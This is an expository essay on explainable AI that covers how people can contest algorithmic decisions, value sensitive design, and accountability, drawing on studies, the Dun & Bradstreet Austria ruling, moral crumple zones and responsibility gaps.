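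A team can tell these barriers apart by asking staff what they would do if they knew the AI was wrong about a case. Someone who would overrule it at once probably lacks information. Someone who would still follow it, or would avoid opening the tool, is more likely to lack authority or fear the consequences.

### What makes people more confident in a decision

The framework's next question is what would make users more confident in their decisions. Ehsan and colleagues suggest approval from peers, a view of past decisions, and support for the user's next step. The doctors and teachers wanted similar things. One doctor would have given more weight to a pain specialist's rejection of a recommended drug than to a third-year resident's. Another asked whether the people behind the system were well-known endocrinologists, pharmacists or a mixed team. But a third doctor objected that other users'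 accounts of their experiences could spread anecdotes at the expense of evidence.

People can become confident for poor reasons. One doctor said they would use the model more if its assumptions led to the same clinical approach as their own. Such agreement is reassuring, but it is weak grounds for confidence if the doctor and the model relied on the same incomplete record. A team that uses the framework's starter question should therefore also ask whether people become more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong, since the question's wording doesn't require this.

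### What it takes to contest a decision

The framework's last question about actionability is how to enable users to contest the AI with confidence. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge an AI-assisted decision and have it reconsidered. Ehsan and colleagues were thinking of employees such as sellers and analysts, but the people subject to these decisions also need contestability, and they usually have less information.

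Freiesleben and colleagues define what a successful challenge has to show. Suppose a lender wants to lend only to people who will repay. It can't know who will, so it estimates the probability from features such as income and lends when the estimate is above a threshold, τ. Let x be the applicant's true features and p(x) the true probability that someone with those features repays. A refusal can then be wrong in two ways:

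- It is **normatively incorrect** if this applicant would in fact have repaid.
- It is **epistemically incorrect** if p(x) is greater than τ, so that the lender's own rule, applied to correct probabilities and correct data, would have approved her.

Common explanations rarely establish either. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to a complex model's outputs for cases close to the one in question. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, which she could reasonably think absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if she is right and LIME's approximation is close enough, this shows only that the model is inaccurate for some similar case. Most models are inaccurate somewhere, so the lender could accept her point and still refuse the loan.

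They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- **Incorrect feature values.** The lender may have recorded a court judgment against someone else with the same name. To use this, the applicant has to see her data and find out what the model would decide with the right values.
- **Predictive multiplicity.** Developers could have trained many equally good models, differing only in choices such as a random starting point. If 70 out of 100 refuse her and 30 approve her, at least 30 of them must be epistemically incorrect about her.
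- **Overruling evidence.** The person may have relevant facts that the model never considers. A student whom software accuses of cheating could produce handwritten notes and early drafts.

For an individual, predictive multiplicity is the least convincing of the three kinds of evidence. The process of choosing a model has at least a 30% chance of producing one that is wrong about the applicant. That isn't the chance that this refusal is wrong, because the 70 models that refused her may be correct. But the lender's choice among equally good models may have decided her case, which is a reason for a person to review it. An applicant can use all three kinds of evidence to hold decision makers to their own standards. This helps in a negotiation, but not if her complaint is that the standards are unfair.

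Evidence is useful only if someone has to consider it. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge to a decision can fail. The person may not know the reason for it, may have no evidence to test that reason, or may have nowhere to take the evidence. An appeal may have no clear criteria for success, and a successful one may not lead to a correction. Legal rights to an explanation mainly address the first of these problems.

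Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they had not. Stewart says that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and does not show that access to such evidence causes success. The coding may also have widened the gap, because claimants who could make a specific, testable claim about the system were counted as having partial access, which made strong cases more likely to fall into that group. Claimants with full access still lost six cases against online platforms because a US law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability.

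*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also argues that contesting a decision depends on background conditions, such as suitable legal protections. It adds that a challenge is harder when a person makes the final decision, because the decision subject then has to learn how that person used the model's recommendation. In practice, people need at least four things besides an explanation:

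- **A channel.** They need to know where to send a challenge, and someone has to be obliged to answer it.
- **A competent reviewer.** The reviewer must understand the evidence, be willing to look beyond the score and have the power to reverse the decision. A clerk who runs the same data through the same model will get the same answer.
- **Time.** One doctor in the study by Mansi and colleagues wanted answers to medical questions within 20 minutes. A teacher said she would lose faith in a system if she had to wait a semester for a correction, because her students needed places now.
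- **Protection from penalty.** Audits deterred sellers from overriding Kuro, and an employee who challenges an AI-generated performance rating may fear worse if the reviewer is their own manager.

An organisation can provide all four without changing the model or its explanations. If it leaves one out, a better explanation is unlikely to make up for it.

### Explanations with nothing to control

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the problem begins earlier, in how researchers design explanation methods. They say most methods do not specify a "well-defined object of control". The methods reveal something about the model but not what people can change, who may change it and within what limits. A developer might use an explanation to alter the training data, while a safety expert might want to impose a rule on the model but have no authority to retrain it. If both get the same chart, neither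 learns from it how to proceed.

Even developers with full access can face this difficulty. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break down a language model's internal activity into parts that researchers try to interpret. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies that found explanations based on these parts inadequate for steering a model's behaviour and less effective than simpler methods.

To support their argument that explainable AI research produces too many methods and too few foundations, researchers had a language model answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classed 77% as proposing new methods, but only 11% as formally defining a goal for explanations and 11% as including user studies. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 13 of whom had trouble fitting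 explanations into their workflows.

These figures support the complaint about neglected definitions and users more strongly than the charge about control, which rests mainly on argument. However, 26 of the 34 survey respondents said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

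One recommendation is to build "role-aware" systems, which would match each type of stakeholder to the changes they may make. Designers would specify what each piece of feedback changes, who may give it, and how it affects the rest of the system. Users could flag problematic behaviour or request a change to how the model makes decisions. A simple version would show people several counterfactuals and let them choose the decision logic that best suits their goals.

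This would be an improvement for the refused applicant if it let her correct her own record and see the new result. It would also force designers to notice when a user isn't allowed to change anything. But Moshkovitz and colleagues are mostly thinking of changes to models and explanations. At SecureCorp, one of the important things to change was a liability contract with a vendor, which no analyst could have altered by giving feedback to Atlas. A company would have to decide who has authority before developers could build that authority into an interface.

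### Is actionability the right measure of an explanation?

Mansi and Riedl, like Ehsan and Riedl, want to judge explanations by their actionability, which is a better standard than whether people like an explanation. But it works poorly when an explanation leads someone to act confidently and wrongly.

Suppose a recourse method tells the applicant that closing two unused credit cards would reverse the refusal. She closes them and gets the loan, but her ability to repay hasn't changed, and a year later she defaults. The explanation was true of the model, but Freiesleben and colleagues would say it failed as recourse, because good recourse changes both the decision and the outcome the lender is trying to predict. An explanation can also mislead by being false, as David's may have been.

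Defenders of actionability can fairly reply that these were not informed actions. But then someone has to check separately whether the explanation is true and whether the action served the person's interests, because counting actions shows neither. Mansi and colleagues include coming to trust a system more in their catalogue of actions, so a misleading explanation could score as well as an honest one.

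Other people want an explanation but have nothing to decide. For example, if a patient collapsed in a waiting room after a triage tool gave her a low score, her family would want to know what happened, even if they didn't want to sue, complain or change the hospital's procedures. Many people would think the hospital owes them the truth out of respect, whatever they do with it. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that understanding a model can be a goal in itself. In their survey, 20 of the 34 respondents chose understanding patterns in data as an aim, making it one of the two most common.

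Mansi and Riedl could include the family by treating understanding as a mental state action. But actionability would then differ little from understanding, and the refused applicant's explanation would count as actionable because she understood it. It seems better to keep the narrower meaning and accept that it doesn't apply to everyone. Evaluators should ask whether an explanation helped a nurse or loan applicant act, and whether the action turned out well. For the family, they should ask whether the hospital's account was true and answered the family's questions.

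## Values: how stakeholders' aims conflict

When a patient collapses, the family may want the truth while the hospital fears a lawsuit. Both could fully understand the triage tool and still disagree about how much the hospital should tell the family. Such conflicts belong in the values block of the six-block framework. Ehsan and colleagues recommend exploring them with value sensitive design, a method Batya Friedman and others have developed since the 1990s.

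### What value sensitive design investigates

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". This definition includes morning tea as well as privacy, but they are most interested in values with moral weight. A value tension arises when serving one value makes it harder to serve another, whether or not the same person holds both. For example, making the picture on Ackerman's distorted video link clearer would tell colleagues more about who is in the office but give each worker less privacy.

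Direct stakeholders use a system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are all the other people its use affects, and designers often ignore them. According to Friedman and colleagues, designers of computerised medical records often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but paid too little attention to patients' privacy. Decision subjects are usually indirect stakeholders, although a patient becomes a direct stakeholder if her doctor goes through the output with her.

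The method combines three kinds of investigation, which a team can repeat in any order:

- **Conceptual:** working out who the stakeholders are, what the relevant values mean and how they might conflict.
- **Empirical:** finding out through interviews, surveys and observation what people value, and whether they act as they say they do.
- **Technical:** examining which values a technology's features support or hinder, and designing better features.

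An early project on web cookies used all three. Friedman and her collaborators first decided that informed consent required disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked two browsers against these criteria and found that in 1999 both still accepted every cookie by default. They modified a browser to list cookies in a sidebar, where users could click on one to learn more or manage it. Evaluations during this work led them to add another criterion, minimal distraction, because people constantly asked for consent may start answering without thinking. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) similarly notes that testing a prototype can reveal value tensions a team missed earlier.

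*A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) describes a typical exercise for eliciting values. The team lists direct and indirect stakeholders, writes down the benefits and harms for each group, matches these to values, and looks for conflicts to investigate. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) used such an analysis to draft a list of values and prepare interview questions, but did not treat it as evidence of what anyone valued.

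*Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) reports that Le Dantec and colleagues criticised early value sensitive design for working from the top down, when people's values depend on their situation. A team that starts with a list of values that includes privacy may find privacy concerns everywhere and fail to notice that staff are more worried about losing their jobs.

### Three conflicts with different remedies

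The framework's starter question is where stakeholders' values conflict and where they agree. This is a good start, but it combines at least three kinds of conflict, and the hypothetical triage tool could involve all of them.

| Conflict | Example at the hospital | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system should do | Nurses want it to flag anyone who might get worse, while doctors want fewer false alarms | Whoever sets the threshold |
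| What to explain, and to whom | Patients want to know why they are waiting, while the vendor wants to keep its model secret | The hospital and vendor, or a court |
| Stated values and incentives | Managers say they respect nurses' judgement, but nurses who disagree with the score have to justify themselves | Managers, by changing the rule |

An explanation could help nurses and doctors see the burden a different threshold would place on each group, but they would still have to choose a threshold. A dispute between patients and the vendor is directly about explanation. The managers' problem may not involve a disagreement about values, since managers and nurses could sincerely share the same values while the rule discourages everyone from acting on them.

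Something similar happened at SalesCorp, which introduced Kuro as a "virtual experienced peer", but sellers who disagreed with it faced audits and escalations. A workshop that asked only about values might have found that everyone favoured good judgement and recorded this as agreement. The framework also asks about the organisation's ethical priorities, but leaders can answer that by repeating company policy. Friedman and colleagues would have a team ask about rewards and economic incentives as well. The team could then ask what happened to the last person who acted on the value in question.

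### Clinicians and their patients' Facebook activity

Most of the conflicts in the framework's mental health case concern what the system should do. *Clinician Perspectives on Using Computational Mental Health Insights* (Yoo, Ernala and colleagues, 2021) gives the original account. Clinicians depend heavily on what patients tell them, but patients may forget symptoms or play them down. The researchers therefore built a prototype that summarised patients' Facebook activity. They used data from eight patients with mood disorders, chosen as the most active of 110 who had agreed to contribute.

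The prototype added graphs to questions from two standard psychiatric assessments. A question about sleep, for example, came with a graph of how many times the patient had posted between midnight and 5 a.m. Questions about mood and suicidal thoughts came with graphs of how many posts had been linked to each topic by machine-learning classifiers. Clinicians saw these counts but not the posts.

The researchers interviewed eight psychiatrists, five clinical psychologists and two social workers at one health centre. Thirteen of these 15 clinicians then joined one of three focus groups. Ehsan and colleagues report 13 interviewees and 13 focus-group members, which could make readers think 26 people took part.

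Clinicians thought the graphs could help them agree with a patient on what to discuss, or check a parent's claim that the patient had not spoken to anyone for months. But the same features caused several conflicts.

Patients who knew their clinician could see their activity might post less, or post more to get help or attention. One clinician feared that vulnerable patients would feel watched even after giving consent. Another expected that the patients whose answers she trusted least would also be the least willing to share their data. If she was right, the tool would mostly cover patients who would have answered honestly anyway.

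Clinicians liked the decision to hide patients' posts, but several wanted to read any that the system had flagged as depressed or suicidal. This was reasonable, because a post about sad music may reveal little about the patient's mood. But the patient may have written the post for friends, and consent to share a count of posts doesn't extend to their text.

One psychiatrist asked whether he would be liable if a patient posted a suicide threat that he could have seen but didn't. Another liked the idea of checking on patients who had missed an appointment, since that is often when they are most ill. Clinicians would find it hard to gain this benefit without taking on more responsibility. The researchers intended clinicians to use the tool only during appointments, but clinicians expected some patients to assume that someone was always watching.

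Classifier errors would make this worse. The classifier for suicidal thoughts was 91% accurate, and the eight patients had each posted about 7,100 times over an average of 6.5 years. If that accuracy held for them, the classifier would mislabel about two posts per patient per week, including both false alarms and missed warnings.

**Workload and roles.** Psychologists and social workers wanted to discuss the graphs with patients, much as they discuss therapy homework. Psychiatrists were more interested in sudden changes after they adjusted a patient's medication. Clinicians worried about the lack of time before appointments and about who would train staff, manage consent and explain the tool to patients. Ehsan and colleagues add that overburdened social workers often work differently from clinicians who prescribe medication to a handful of patients. A tool that saves a psychiatrist time could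 therefore create work for a social worker.

Clinicians could also work against each other. If a therapist saw that a patient was getting worse and that the psychiatrist had not used this information, she might not know whether the psychiatrist had missed it or had reason to doubt it. Ehsan and colleagues suggest storing the insights with meeting notes in the patient's health record and showing how other clinicians reached their decisions. This could help a team coordinate but would also give busy clinicians more to read. Patients who already feared surveillance might not welcome a permanent record.

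The patients who contributed data did not take part in the interviews or focus groups, though they could have given the researchers a better idea of whether they would post less. The study is good evidence of conflicts among clinicians, but its evidence of conflicts between clinicians and patients consists of what clinicians expected patients to feel.

### A credit score and a trade secret

A person's wish for an explanation can conflict with a company's wish to keep its methods secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile telephone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it.

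CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The agency appealed, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had sent her a score showing very good credit, the opposite of what the operator had relied on, and its only explanation was that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight.

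An Austrian federal court ruled against the agency in October 2019. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had already done enough, although it had given CK nothing new. She challenged that decision in a second court, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose. The expert said this included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to provide scores it had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers. The second court then asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

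The dispute concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of the person's data the company used. The company must provide it even if the system is complex.

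CK therefore had a right to more than the agency had given her, but not necessarily to the whole algorithm. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The agency would also have to explain any difference between its real assessment and the one it had described to CK.

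This right is meant to help people contest decisions. A counterfactual helps only modestly with that, because it doesn't show whether the decision was wrong. CK had a separate right to see her personal data and check that it was correct, which could help her more if the agency had made a factual mistake.

The Court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. The Court did not itself decide whether CK's interest outweighed the agency's. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow a country to fix the result in advance. Protecting a secret also must not leave the person with no information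 at all.

This handles the conflict fairly well, because the company can argue for secrecy but does not decide whether it is justified. An official who sees the secret information can also check whether the explanation is true, which CK could not easily do alone. However, more than five years passed between the first court's decision and the ruling from Luxembourg, in a dispute about €10 a month. Most people would have given up long before then. The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help a patient whose nurse considers a triage score before deciding.

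### When finding a conflict helps to settle it

Some conflicts become much easier to settle once people know about them. SecureCorp's leaders, for example, renegotiated the vendor contract after learning how little their staff could find out about Atlas. In the cookie project, the designers could give users more information without interrupting them, so they did not have to choose between consent and convenience. *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) also cites a study of a corporation's groupware, or shared office software, as an example of value sensitive design easing tensions between groups of stakeholders.

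In these cases, someone was missing a fact, or a better design could serve both values. Neither was true of CK's dispute. She and the agency each knew what the other wanted, and the conflict continued until a court ruled on it. The mental health study revealed much about clinicians' fear of liability, but neither an interview nor a new graph could change what the law or their hospital expected of them. Yoo and colleagues concluded that clinicians would need support from their institutions.

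Discussing a conflict openly can also be risky for the people involved. A seller who admits in a workshop that she ignores the company's pricing tool has told her managers something they could use against her. Before inviting such admissions, a team should know who will hear them and whether anyone present can change the rule she is avoiding. If nobody can, private interviews are probably better than a workshop.

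### Participation and who decides

The best argument for involving stakeholders is that designers cannot reliably guess what other people care about. Friedman and colleagues describe a project that tested whether a live video of a public plaza could replace a window for office workers. The researchers realised that people crossing the plaza were also stakeholders, because they would appear on the screen without knowing it. The researchers surveyed 750 of these people and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, which the researchers could not have learned by asking only the office workers.

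Participation can also make people more willing to help carry out a decision. At SecureCorp, staff said they felt included because they were solving the problem with the researchers. But people can feel included without having any power, hence the common objection that stakeholders may take part in discussions while the most powerful party still makes the decision.

The SecureCorp project gives this objection some support. Ehsan and colleagues say they balanced power "as much as feasible" and took care when talking to leaders so that no party felt blamed. This was probably wise, since only the leaders could renegotiate the contract. But the analysts got better terms because their leaders agreed to seek them. If the leaders had refused, the framework would not have obliged them to reconsider.

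Defenders can reply that influence is worth having even without a final say, and the analysts did benefit. Participation can also include real power, as it does under the Scandinavian union rules that Ackerman described, and the ruling in CK's case gives an outside authority the final decision. Neither the rules nor the ruling depends on the employer or company being sympathetic.

Another objection is that value sensitive design has no rule for ranking values. Friedman and colleagues ask whether moral values should outweigh others, such as aesthetic preferences, but leave each project to decide. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) notes that the method also raises the question of whose values a design should support. A company can easily answer that question in its own favour.

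Some procedures help design teams choose between stakeholders' conflicting aims. According to *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024), experts have recommended approaches that aggregate, consolidate or alternate between many people's values. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018) describes another procedure, called value dams and flows, in which a team removes any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose (a dam) and accepts options that enough of them like (a flow).

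Suppose a hospital asks 20 clinicians and 20 patients about two versions of the Facebook tool. It will drop any version that more than 10% strongly object to, and consider adopting one that at least half support. The figures are invented.

| Version | Clinicians for / strongly against | Patients for / strongly against | Everyone for / strongly against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts between appointments | 14 / 1 | 8 / 6 | 55% / 17.5% |
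| Graphs reviewed together in appointments | 12 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 57.5% / 2.5% |

If the hospital asks only clinicians, the alerts pass, with 70% in favour and 5% strongly against. If it includes patients, strong objections rule out the alerts and the graphs pass. But if the hospital had set the limit for objections at 20%, the alerts would have passed too. The procedure protects minorities better than a simple majority vote, but whoever chooses the participants and the limits can still determine the result.

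The lack of a fixed ranking is therefore less of a weakness than it seems. The Court of Justice did not rank privacy and trade secrets either, and it rejected an Austrian law that came close to doing so. But it said who must decide, required that person to consider both sides, and ruled out giving CK nothing. Value sensitive design, at least as the six-block framework uses it, has no such requirements. A company could add them by naming someone outside the project to settle disputes and agreeing in advance on a minimum that every affected person will receive.

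The most serious objection to the framework's evidence is that almost none of it comes from decision subjects. Developers and users could find shared interests more easily because they had the same employer, and sellers, engineers and managers all wanted SalesCorp to do well. SalesCorp's clients may have wanted something else. If Kuro helped sellers charge more, its success came partly at the clients' expense. Nobody seems to have asked clients what they thought of the tool or its explanations.

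One reply is that these clients were companies that could negotiate or walk away, so they needed less protection than a patient or loan applicant. Another is that the framework already recommends value sensitive design, which includes looking for indirect stakeholders. Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that a team could include decision subjects. As the mental health study shows, a team can also identify patients as stakeholders without consulting them.

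Researchers have developed ways to give affected people a larger role in designing algorithms. Ehsan and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues on value-sensitive algorithm design, which involves stakeholders early in the design process, and a framework by Lee and colleagues that lets people build an algorithmic policy for their own community. However, *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* found that few responsible AI toolkits explicitly focused on value-sensitive design.

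There still seems to be little evidence on whether participation improves AI systems for decision subjects or only records more of their concerns. A useful study would record what patients or applicants asked for, which requests the organisation accepted, and whether its decisions about those people changed afterwards. In the Facebook project, researchers could start by asking the patients who contributed data whether they would want their clinicians to receive alerts, and letting them refuse.

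## Accountability: who answers for a decision made with AI

Suppose a triage nurse in the invented hospital does what the managers want and follows a low score, leaving a patient in the waiting room, where the patient collapses. The score was low because the software had filled in a normal blood pressure before anyone took a reading. Under the values block of the six-block framework, the hospital would ask how people and the AI share accountability for such a decision. It would first have to define accountability, because people use the word to mean different things, from blame to the duties in a job description.

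### An actor, a forum, an account and a consequence

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a manager, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. The consequences range from a fine to bad publicity, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a mistake but usually relies on parliament to force a correction. Bovens thought the possibility of consequences was essential, because without it the actor is only providing information.

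By this definition, a vendor that publishes a Model Card is transparent but not yet accountable, since nobody in particular has to examine the card or respond to it. Consulting staff before buying a tool isn't accountability either, because it lets them influence a decision in advance, whereas an accountable actor mainly has to justify what it has already done.

Accountability also differs from four related ideas:

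- **Causal responsibility** means having contributed to the outcome. The invented blood pressure value helped cause the delay, but a line of code can't justify itself to anyone.
- **Moral blame** means deserving criticism. The nurse may deserve none and still have to explain to her manager what she did.
- **Legal liability** means having to pay or accept a penalty under the law. In some circumstances the hospital may have to compensate the patient even if no member of staff was at fault.
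- **Task ownership** means having a job to do. A manager may own the job of maintaining the tool without anyone ever asking how well they do it.

The next table applies Bovens's accountability relationship to the nurse's case, assuming that one company developed the model and another sold it to the hospital. The losses shown are those each party might face, but the actual losses depend on the contracts and the country.

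| Actor | Forum | Account it can give | Control it had | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse (user) | Senior doctor, professional regulator | Why she followed the score | She could override it, but had to justify doing so | Discipline, reputation, job |
| Hospital (employer) | Health regulator, court | Why it bought the tool and ran it before the reading | Workflow, staffing, rules on overriding | Compensation, bad publicity |
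| Developer | Vendor, court | Why the software treats a missing reading as normal | Data, design, testing | Cost of repairs |
| Vendor | Hospital, court | What it told the hospital about missing readings | Instructions, training, updates | Lost contract, unless its terms protect it |
| AI system | None | None, though it can produce records and lists of features | It produced the score but could not choose to act otherwise | None |

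The nurse is the easiest to find and question, but she knows the least about the score. The developer could explain the blood pressure value, but may never meet anyone who represents the patient. The patient suffers the worst loss but made none of the decisions.

The AI system can't be an actor in Bovens's sense because it can't suffer consequences. Only people and organisations can answer for the outcome of a task they share with an AI, so the framework's question about how people and the AI share accountability is misleading.

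When many people contributed to a decision, a forum can struggle to establish who should answer for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to deal with it. The forum can hold the whole organisation to account, so it doesn't have to find the employee responsible. It can call the person at the top, who then questions subordinates internally. It can pick any member of the organisation to answer for the rest, which is quick but rarely fair, because it treats a director who ordered a fraud like a statistician who processed the figures. Or it can judge each person's own contribution, as medical disciplinary tribunals do. Bovens considers this last approach the fairest for punishment. But it takes time, so a patient seeking compensation would probably do better to claim it from the hospital and leave the hospital to investigate its staff and suppliers.

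### Does accountability need its own block?

Ehsan and colleagues had some reason to put accountability under values. People's opinions about who should answer for a mistake reflect their values, and the staff who helped design the framework wanted a short list of topics. But a team explores the values block mainly through participation. A workshop could establish that everyone at the hospital thinks nurses should not take all the blame, yet leave in place a disciplinary policy that puts it all on them. To discover this, the team would have to read the policy and the vendor's contract, and talk to lawyers, insurers and purchasing staff, none of whom the framework suggests for the values block.

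A separate block seems worth the extra work when a wrong output can injure people or cost them a job or a loan. A team working on music recommendations could leave it out. Bovens's definition supplies most of the starter questions:

- Who has to explain a wrong decision, and to whom?
- What can that forum see and ask?
- What can happen to the person or organisation that answers?
- Could they have prevented the mistake?

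At SecureCorp, these questions might have led the researchers to the vendor's liability terms sooner.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame for things they could not control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation instead.

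One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots had to fly the plane without the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. His colleague tried to take over, but neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

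The plane's angle soon became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning returned. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators identified several causes, including the sensors, the feedback from the plane's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. One did not mention until its second half that Airbus had already recognised the sensors' icing problem and begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

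Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame. But pilots who spend most flights monitoring the automation get little practice flying without it.

Some criticism of the pilots was fair. Elish says they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, but she argues that they took too large a share of the blame. She chose her cases to illustrate this problem, so they don't show how often it happens.

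She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians' only sign that the machine had malfunctioned was patients' reports of pain. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault, and a newspaper headline blamed the computer. Operators therefore seem most likely to become crumple zones when an accident makes the news immediately and they could have noticed that something was wrong. SecureCorp's analysts believed that Julie had lost her job in much the same way, although her case got no news coverage.

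### Responsibility gaps

Elish was concerned that the wrong person takes the blame, while Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), was concerned that nobody could fairly take it. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

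Machines that keep learning upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay because the lift had changed its settings since it left the factory. The delay isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

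He acknowledged in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This concession weakens his argument more than he allowed. A company that can't predict a particular error may still know that some errors will happen, and it can choose where to use the machine and how people can recover from its mistakes. The argument also applies less to models that stay fixed between updates. If the triage model was fixed, its developers could have found the invented blood pressure value by testing the model with that reading missing.

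Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. They add that large bureaucracies can produce such gaps without learning machines. The right-hand column below applies their four gaps to the triage tool.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves the blame | Everyone acted reasonably on what they knew |
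| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | The nurse can't tell the patient why her score was low |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain itself to the public | A public hospital relies on a private company's secret model |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Developers look only at average accuracy and never ask about missing readings |

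A better explanation of the score could help the nurse talk to the patient, and might help the hospital answer the public. It would not make anyone culpable if nobody was at fault, or give developers who never considered missing readings more reason to do so. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that promoters of explainable AI risk "technical solutionism", the belief that better technology alone can solve a social problem. They make a similar criticism of lawyers who rely only on new liability rules. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system of people, rules and technology to fit the relevant human reasons and abilities. They only sketch how to do this.

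Philosophers still disagree about the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls it defective and proposes two narrower concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

### Should accountability follow control?

Elish and Matthias both rely on a connection between accountability and control. One can set out the argument as follows:

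1. It is fair to hold people to account for an outcome only as far as they could control it.
2. The user, the employer and the companies that built and sold an AI system usually share control over decisions made with it.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold the user alone to account.
4. People who have to answer for what they control have a reason to improve it, and people who never have to answer for it have less reason.
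5. Accountability should therefore follow control, both to be fair and to prevent further mistakes.

The first premise is convincing for blame and punishment but too strong for accountability in general. A hospital director who had never heard of the problem with blood pressure readings would still owe the patient's family an explanation. Ministers similarly answer to parliament for what their civil servants do. It can also be fair to make the hospital pay compensation without proving that anyone there could have prevented the mistake, because the hospital chose to use the tool and can insure itself.

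The fourth premise also needs a qualification. Accountability encourages people to improve what they can change, but people who have to answer for things they can't change may avoid the tool, as the analysts at SecureCorp did.

When several parties could each have prevented a harm without the others, each can answer in full for their own omission. The nurse could have prevented the collapse by taking the reading herself, the hospital by running the score later, and the developer by leaving the missing value blank. Dividing control among them into shares that add up to 100% can leave everyone with a share too small to matter.

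Elish describes a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was apparently looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, investigators reported that Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian. The car's built-in safety features, which might have braked in time, did not operate when Uber's software was driving. If the driver was inattentive, that is a reason to hold her accountable, but it doesn't make Uber less accountable for testing the car with its automatic braking disabled.

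Users sometimes have only nominal control over an AI, because they have the power to overrule it but no realistic chance of using that power well. Faas and colleagues summarise four conditions for effective oversight given by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need the power to intervene, which is all an override button provides, as well as enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (they can't be exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly.

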